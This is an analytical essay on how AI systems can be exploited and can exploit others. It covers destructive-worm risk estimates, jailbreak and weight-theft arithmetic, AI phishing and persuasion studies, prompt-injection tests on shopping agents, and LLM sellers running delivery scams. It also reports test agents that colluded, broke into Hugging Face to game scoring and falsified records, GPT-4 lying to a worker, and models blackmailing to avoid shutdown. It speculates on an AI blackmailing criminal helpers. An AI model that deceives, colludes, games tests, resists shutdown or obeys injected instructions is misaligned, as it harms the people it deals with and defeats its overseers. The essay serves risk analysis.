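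Halstead and Righetti chose this question because they think the exploit is by far the hardest part of making a worm that destroys data. Before 2005, amateurs often released worms that infected large numbers of computers. One of these, ILOVEYOU, took an estimated two weeks of one person's work. Security has since improved enough that most people can't carry out such attacks. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya would each have required at least a year of work by someone as skilled as a state's hackers.

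They broke the risk into three parts: how many attackers could make such a worm, how willing those attackers would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers are 85% likely to be willing, that a worm does $10 billion of damage on average, and that AI raises a willing attacker's chance of success from 2% to 30% a year. The expected damage would rise from $170 million a year to about $2.6 billion.

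Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. In the main scenario, the best AI models would be open-weight and have no safeguards, and a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use them to develop an elite exploit alone in three months. The three-part calculation suggested that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the total directly, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 about tripled.

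These are rough figures. Only 21 people completed the first round of the survey, and just four of the 17 who completed the second were experts. Respondents disagreed widely, and they were predicting the effects of a hypothetical test result, so nobody will be able to score most of their answers. The study leaves out worms that rewrite themselves after release, physical damage, and harm to people's health, all of which could matter more in a catastrophe than the economic losses it counts.

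AI has also advanced faster than the respondents expected. The median expert thought models would reach the study's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. After they answered, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti do not think the threshold has been met, because Anthropic has not released a version without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet it.

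The study is more directly about a very expensive disaster than a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done about $100 billion of damage, which the world would probably have survived without lasting collapse. But their findings about who would release such a worm apply more broadly. The table gives estimates of the chance that at least one attacker of each kind would, within a year, be willing to release a data-destroying worm if they could.

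| Kind of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures for hobbyists are high partly because the survey put their number at about a million. If each of them had a 1 in 200,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 99%.

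By these estimates, the attackers most willing to cause mass destruction have the least skill. Their lack of skill has probably protected the world from many attacks. An AI model that does the skilled work for anyone who can jailbreak, steal or download it would remove much of that protection, even if professional criminals remained as cautious as before.

### Why criminals hold back

The usual reply is that criminals want money and do not want to provoke governments. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days, and drivers in the south-east panic-bought petrol. DarkSide, the gang that supplied the ransomware, said it aimed to make money and not to create problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets in future. Within about a week, it said it had lost control of some of its servers and was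 closing down.

The same month, a gang called Conti attacked Ireland's public health service, which turned off its computers across the country. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper. Conti had demanded about $20 million, but six days after the attack it handed over the decryption key for free. The gang thereby gave up its best means of forcing the government to pay, though it still threatened to publish or sell patients' data.

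Halstead and Righetti found no case in which a profit-seeking gang released a worm that it intended or expected to cause broad destruction. The Conficker worm spread so far and attracted so much attention that its creators thought it too dangerous to use. In 2021, the ransomware gang BlackMatter said it avoided certain sectors because of the risk of repercussions. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, but it made arrests over the Colonial attack after the attack became a diplomatic problem.

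Indiscriminate destruction is also a poor way to make money. A gang that infects 100,000 computers has to negotiate with thousands of victims, many of whom have little money. WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransoms, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one carefully planned operation.

All this is good evidence that most professional criminals would rather not cause a catastrophe. For the teams of ten, the category that includes the major gangs, Halstead and Righetti estimated only 4%, but the median expert in their survey said 60% and the median forecaster 90%. Some of the disagreement may arise because the category also covers well-funded terrorist groups, which might not care about arrest or profit. Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their figure, which they base partly on the absence of past attacks. That absence might not continue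 if AI made such attacks much easier.

### How thieves can cause more harm than they want

The two gangs reconsidered only after they had done the damage. DarkSide promised to choose its targets more carefully when the pipeline was already closed, and Ireland's health service needed until September to restore its systems even though it had the decryption key. In a catastrophe, the criminals might have no later chance to reconsider.

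Gangs also sometimes attack the wrong target by mistake. In September 2020, ransomware shut down much of the University Hospital in Düsseldorf. The ransom note was addressed to the nearby university, and when police told the attackers they had hit a hospital, they provided the decryption key. By then an ambulance had taken a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors investigated whether the delay had killed her but could not prove it. An AI agent that chose its own targets for a gang might make the same mistake in many places before anyone corrected it.

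The NotPetya worm shows how badly even skilled attackers can misjudge the effects of their software. The American and British governments blamed it on Russian military intelligence. In June 2017, the attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware, but it gave victims no working way to recover their files. It spread through the internal networks of multinational companies to their offices around the world.

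The NotPetya worm forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did about $10 billion of damage in all, and they think its makers designed it to confine the harm to Ukraine. It also hit companies in Russia, which they suggest may be one reason Russia has not released another worm since.

Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya during a war, so the case does not refute the argument about criminals' motives. But it undermines that argument's assumption that people who want limited damage can limit it. A criminal gang would probably understand a hijacked model less well than Russian military intelligence understood NotPetya.

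A thief can also pass his access to someone with different aims. Hackers have an established market for selling access to companies' networks, mostly to ransomware gangs, and a seller has little way to check what a buyer wants. States have used criminals' access too. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's security service with directing criminal hackers who had broken into Yahoo. The officers wanted to read the email of journalists and officials, while one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, searched accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers.

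A gang that was afraid to hold a power company to ransom could still profit from a flaw in the company's AI agent by selling the flaw to a government preparing for war. The sale might even seem safer to the gang than using the flaw itself, since nothing visible would happen until the buyer used it. The gang's caution would then have delayed the attack, but a more capable attacker would carry it out.

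### Whether better robustness would prevent misuse

Some AI safety researchers doubt that making AI systems harder to exploit would do much against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can't jailbreak a model may be able to steal its weights or download a similar model. Supporters of robustness research sometimes respond by limiting their claim to models that developers offer as online services, and treating theft and open release as separate problems.

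That is a fair way to divide up the research, but it leaves the question of how much the world gains from solving one problem without the others. Suppose attackers can get a dangerous skill by jailbreaking a model, stealing one or downloading one, with independent chances j, t and o. The chance that at least one of these works is:

1 − (1 − j)(1 − t)(1 − o)

If j is 50%, t is 10% and o is 60%, the chance is 82%. Cutting j to 5% lowers the chance only to 66%. But if o is 10%, the same cut in j lowers the chance from about 60% to 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why resistance to jailbreaks reduces the risk much more when nobody has released an equally capable open-weight model.

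According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI. Robust models might therefore only delay misuse until an open-weight model catches up with them.

A delay is still useful if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies: keeping models closed with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before an open-weight release. The median expert and the median forecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. But several respondents doubted four months would be long enough, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. They also thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while sophisticated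 ones would find ways around them. Stopping less skilled attackers is still important because they are the most willing to release a destructive worm.

Another reason to doubt the value of robustness is that a catastrophe may be hard to cause with any model. Defenders can use AI to repair the flaws that attackers find with it. A person who wants to cause mass destruction also has to ask the right questions, solve the problems the model can't, and avoid attracting attention for months. A hostile AI could supply that skill and persistence itself, which makes it a different and perhaps greater danger than a human with a jailbroken model. Biological weapons may make a catastrophe easier to cause, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update.

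The spying campaign is some evidence to the contrary. People did only 10 to 20% of the work, and future models may need even less help. An attacker would still need the determination to start, but less of the competence that such attacks used to require.

The debate is mostly about the skills attackers could gain from AI, but robustness has a clearer benefit when they want the access a particular system has been given. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but this doesn't give them control of the agent that schedules repairs for a power company. To get that, they have to hijack the agent, break into its owner's computers or persuade an employee to help. Resistance to prompt injection would make hijacking harder, however many models were freely available. An agent built on an open-weight model would be more exposed, though, because attackers could practise on an identical copy of the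 model.

### What this means for the risk model

In the earlier model, when people gave an exploitable system less power than a secure one, the exploitable system was safer only if h was below 0.018. When they gave both the same power, h had to be below 0.006.

We can estimate h by multiplying three probabilities: that someone hijacks a powerful system, that the hijacker or a later buyer is destructive or careless enough to risk a catastrophe, and that control of the system is enough to cause one. If these are 50%, 10% and 20%, h is 0.01. Exploitability would then reduce the overall risk if it made people withhold power, and increase it if it didn't. If the second probability were only 1%, h would be 0.001 and exploitability would reduce the risk in both cases.

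Nobody knows the true values of these chances. The restraint of profit-seeking gangs is a reason to estimate the second chance as low, but the resale of access and the number of amateurs who would cause destruction if they could are reasons to estimate it higher. A flaw shared by many copies of an AI system raises the third chance, since an attacker who controls ten power companies' agents can do more harm than one who controls a single agent.

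Jailbreaks and stolen weights do not fit into h so neatly. The model multiplies h by d, the chance that people give the system dangerous power, but a thief who runs a stolen model does not need anyone to trust it. The formula therefore needs another term:

risk = d × [m × (1 − s) + h] + u

Here u is the extra chance of a catastrophe because people can jailbreak or steal AI models. Keeping exploitable agents out of power stations does not reduce u. In the earlier example, exploitability halved the risk from 0.016 to 0.008, so a u of more than 0.008 would outweigh that benefit.

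Open-weight models make u smaller but the world more dangerous. If attackers can download an open-weight model with the skills they want, they can do harm without exploiting a closed one. If a comparable open-weight model appears six months after the closed one, jailbreaks and theft are responsible for the harm attackers do with those skills during those six months.

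## Whether AI systems would exploit people, criminals and one another

AI systems can exploit people, companies and one another, just as criminals can exploit AI systems. To ruin a hostile AI, thieves would have to take more from it than it took from everyone else. Suppose an AI increases its holdings by 15% a month through fraud and theft. If thieves then take 10% of the total each month, its holdings still grow by 3.5% a month (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035) and double in about 20 months. If thieves take 15%, its holdings shrink by about 2% a month.

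### Loopholes in software, markets and law

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued early on that AI systems would be good at exploitation. He defines a hack as a clever, unintended use of a system that defeats the purpose of its rules at the expense of another part of the system. By this definition, people can hack a tax code as well as a computer. After a 2017 American law limited the deduction for property taxes, some people tried to avoid the limit by paying their 2018 property taxes early. The tax authority ruled out most such payments before the year ended. But a mistake in the same law imposed large tax bills on the families of dead soldiers, and Congress still had not corrected it almost four years later.

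Schneier thinks AI systems could find thousands of new loopholes in tax codes, banking regulations and political processes, far more than legislators could close at their usual pace. If so, a hostile AI might get rich without breaking the law, and the police would have no obvious reason to stop it.

Someone might tell an AI to look for loopholes, or it might find one by accident while pursuing another goal. Schneier describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture and rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. Schneier considers accidental hacks more dangerous than deliberate ones because people might never notice them.

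In an interview that year, *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021), he called this idea "super speculative" for the time being. Because an AI needed clear rules, a goal and feedback, he expected the first AI hacks in finance and thought ambiguous rules would protect other institutions for a while. That protection is weaker now that language models can work with laws and contracts written in ordinary prose.

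Schneier expects defenders to benefit most in the long run. A software company could use AI to find flaws in a program before releasing it, and a journalist could use AI to find loopholes in a bill before legislators voted on it. But old software and old laws would remain vulnerable in the meantime, and legislators might leave a loophole open even after the public learned of it.

### Deceiving people

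The most direct evidence that AI can exploit people comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a misleading message to get someone to click on a link or reveal a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

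If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the margin of error for the 54% figures is about 20 percentage points either way. So the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts, but it clearly did much better than the control.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) supports this with a larger experiment. It tested 7,700 people with a system that started from an email address, collected personal information about its owner and wrote a tailored message. According to Phishing Tackle, a security training company, these messages nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. That is less than the five cents assumed earlier for finding out the name of a stranger's dog. According to BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the researchers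 advise organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage in advance.

The thief still has to turn a click into money, and an AI may be able to persuade people to help with that too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In text chats about British policy, AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters all had time to prepare and could win cash prizes, and four were world champions.

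The researchers also tested whether people would give up money, by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI held to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so an AI would lose little persuasiveness by being dishonest.

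Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would hardly matter to a scammer, who needs to persuade someone only once, but an AI that needed human helpers for years would have to keep persuading them or pay them.

For an AI to persuade people, they also have to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

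The main difficulty was raising the subject. Only 60% of the people with the persuasive chatbot ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But if those people accounted for the whole effect, the effect on them would average only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Brief, disguised arguments therefore seem to have little effect even on people who encounter them.

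Together, these studies suggest that AI is better at fraud than at quietly changing what a whole population believes. A fraudster can start the conversation and ask for something specific. People can also be persuaded to act without changing their opinions much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI persuasion raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. None of these experiments asked anyone to take a serious risk, such as helping an AI escape from its developer.

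### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers had made some of the tasks impossible by mistake.

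Researchers from two AI safety organisations spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it and reject any cheating. They hoped that information at Hugging Face would help them get past this check, but OpenAI had not included one.

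Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack resembles the uninstructed hacking that Schneier feared. He expected an AI to cheat because it had no concept of cheating, but METR found that these agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Teaching AI systems where the limits are may therefore not be enough to make them respect those limits.

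The incident also showed how well AI agents can organise themselves. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent set up the board and, as its computing allowance ran low, handed its work to a successor with more. The successor assigned tasks to hundreds of other agents. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing the test, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

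The agents were also learning to mislead whoever assessed them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained falsified actions. These were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better falsifications. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records, and those agents were often unreliable. The investigation also used about $400,000 of computing, which an ordinary victim of crime could not afford.

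Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the attack as a warning shot and cites researchers who say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. The test was unusual because OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack, and many had no honest way to succeed. An agent that books meetings has less reason to attack anyone. Still, these agents damaged a company's security without seeking money, and the reasons professional criminals hold back, such as fear of prison, did not apply to them.

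The agents' false belief about the scoring was also a weakness. It spread to hundreds of them and shaped several days of their work. Someone who understood it could perhaps have planted a message that sent them in a harmless direction. But nobody did, and the agents could do a lot in a few days.

### Criminals as partners and victims

A hostile AI could buy stolen passwords from hackers, or hire people to open bank accounts and install computers. Some of this has already happened in tests. In 2023, testers had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and helped it with the task. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. In an Anthropic experiment in 2025, models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. The researchers had designed the situation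 to leave the models few other options.

These cases show that AI systems can deceive and blackmail people. Nobody seems to have documented an AI buying stolen access or recruiting a gang for its own purposes, so what follows is conjecture.

Criminals might be easy to deceive because they often deal with strangers under false names. A hacker who sells access to a company's network can't ask the buyer for identification, and may not care whether the buyer is human. An AI could also set a trap for thieves who tried to rob it, much as defenders set decoys for AI hackers. It could leave a wallet containing a little money where thieves would find it, to learn who they were.

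AI systems could also blackmail criminals. In the earlier example, a launderer who saw a 20% chance of the arrangement ending with each payment would earn twice as much by robbing an AI as by staying honest, or $10,000 instead of $5,000 if each payment were $10,000. But suppose the AI has kept evidence that could send him to prison, and he would pay $500,000 to avoid that. A chance of just over 1% that the AI would inform the police is then enough to outweigh the $5,000 he would gain by robbing it.

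The threat works only if the launderer believes that the AI will survive the theft and is willing to draw attention to itself. He could also inform on the AI, perhaps in exchange for a lighter sentence. The people who look after its computers can switch them off, which is a stronger threat than any the AI could make from a distance. Much would depend on how easily the AI could replace its helpers. An AI with many suppliers could keep operating after losing one, but each additional helper would be another person who might betray it.

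Criminals would have AI systems to help them too. They could download an open-weight model and use it to look for flaws in the hostile AI or to check whether a new customer was lying. They would be at a disadvantage if the hostile AI came from a leading company and was more capable than any model they could download, steal or jailbreak.

### AI agents that cheat AI agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study AI agents that shop for people. Some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents could search for businesses, ask them questions and pay. In some tests, the researchers added manipulative text to a business's description, such as false awards, invented reviews, warnings that rival restaurants would cause food poisoning, and hidden instructions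 to choose that business.

The results varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tricks. Hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open-weight models redirect every payment to the dishonest business. False awards and invented reviews also worked especially well on the open-weight models.

Every model also had a weakness that businesses could exploit without lying. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third, so answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests. A model that resists deliberate tricks can therefore still be predictable enough for someone to profit from it.

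How much such a habit hurts the customer depends on what the agent is buying. In this market, a suitable purchase was worth about twice its average price to the customer, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. If a meal costs $10, the customer gains $10 when the agent chooses well and loses $10 when it chooses badly, so the agent has to choose well more than half the time to be useful. A seller who always answered first with an unsuitable offer could leave the customer worse off than with no agent.

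Microsoft's researchers wrote the manipulative descriptions themselves, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. A newer experiment, Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), tested whether AI sellers would cheat buyers. Squire told ten models to offer free garden furniture and get the buyer to pay for delivery in advance, a common fraud on second-hand sites. She used no jailbreak, and the same model played seller and buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running the models cost about 2.5 cents per successful fraud, while the seller asked for $70, or $35 in advance if the buyer hesitated.

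Fraud of this kind used to depend on human labour. Squire cites an estimate by United Nations investigators that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. A gang that can replace them with a model can approach many more victims, and a hostile AI could run the same scams without a gang.

As sellers, Grok refused every time and Anthropic's Opus usually let the buyer pay on delivery instead. But in 133 conversations, a seller recognised that it might be taking part in a scam and still took the money. When buyers demanded proof of identity, some sellers invented it. Moonshot AI's Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid each time.

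The buyers' behaviour is weaker evidence, because their instructions specified what would convince them. Most paid readily, but when Squire told them not to send money to strangers they couldn't identify, they paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. In one conversation, a seller broke off to give an honest warning, and the buyer dismissed it as a prompt injection. Training an agent to ignore instructions from strangers may also make it ignore good advice.

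### When every system is exploitable

FAR.AI considered several outcomes for a world without robust AI systems. The systems or their owners might deter one another with threats of retaliation, agree not to attack, or submit to one system strong enough to protect itself. If none of these happened, the conflict would continue.

Deterrence works best when there are few possible attackers and victims can identify them. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and a country can usually tell where a missile came from. Many more people could use AI to attack a computer system, and it is often hard to prove who was responsible. Suppose each possible attacker has a 1% chance per year of ignoring the threat of retaliation. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five possible attackers and about 63% with 100. FAR.AI suggests that attackers who fear retaliation might limit themselves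 mostly to spying, which is easier to hide.

An agreement between AI systems could in theory be stronger than a treaty between countries, because the systems might be able to change themselves so that they could not attack other members. Each system would have to verify that the others had changed, but nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never take a given action. A system that only pretended to change would have an advantage over those that kept the agreement.

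A dominant system would end much of the conflict but also remove the restraint that the conflict provided. If the system was misaligned, its dominance could be the catastrophe, since people might never regain control. FAR.AI notes that rival developers might foresee this and build one system together to serve all of them. It compares this to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given the United Nations a monopoly on nuclear technology but was never adopted.

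If the conflict continued, it might consist mainly of theft. FAR.AI points out that theft moves wealth around and may destroy less of it than a war would. In that case, mutual exploitation could stop any one system from accumulating enough to become dangerous, much as the crowding-out argument claims. Schneier is more pessimistic, warning of AI systems that hack one another, with people as "little more than collateral damage".

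Rival systems can restrain a hostile AI only if they are able to exploit it and inclined to oppose it. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that they would oppose it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. These agents had similar training and tasks, so systems from competing companies might behave differently. But if many of the world's agents run on a few models, an agent's potential rivals may be copies of the same model.

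Rivals could also do serious harm while restraining one another. Suppose two AI systems fight for control of the computers that run a country's banks and power stations. Even if neither wins, the fight could cut people off from money and electricity. In the earlier model, such rivalry raises s, because rivals can stop a hostile AI, and h, because they can hijack systems that people depend on. If rivalry lowered the chance of one system taking permanent control from 2% to 1%, but added a 1.5% chance that the fighting caused a lasting collapse of essential services, the total risk would rise from 2% to 2.5%.

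Exploitation is also likely to restrain the most dangerous AI system least. Two systems of similar ability might each find flaws in the other and keep it from growing, but a system far ahead of the rest could exploit them while they struggled to find any flaw in it.
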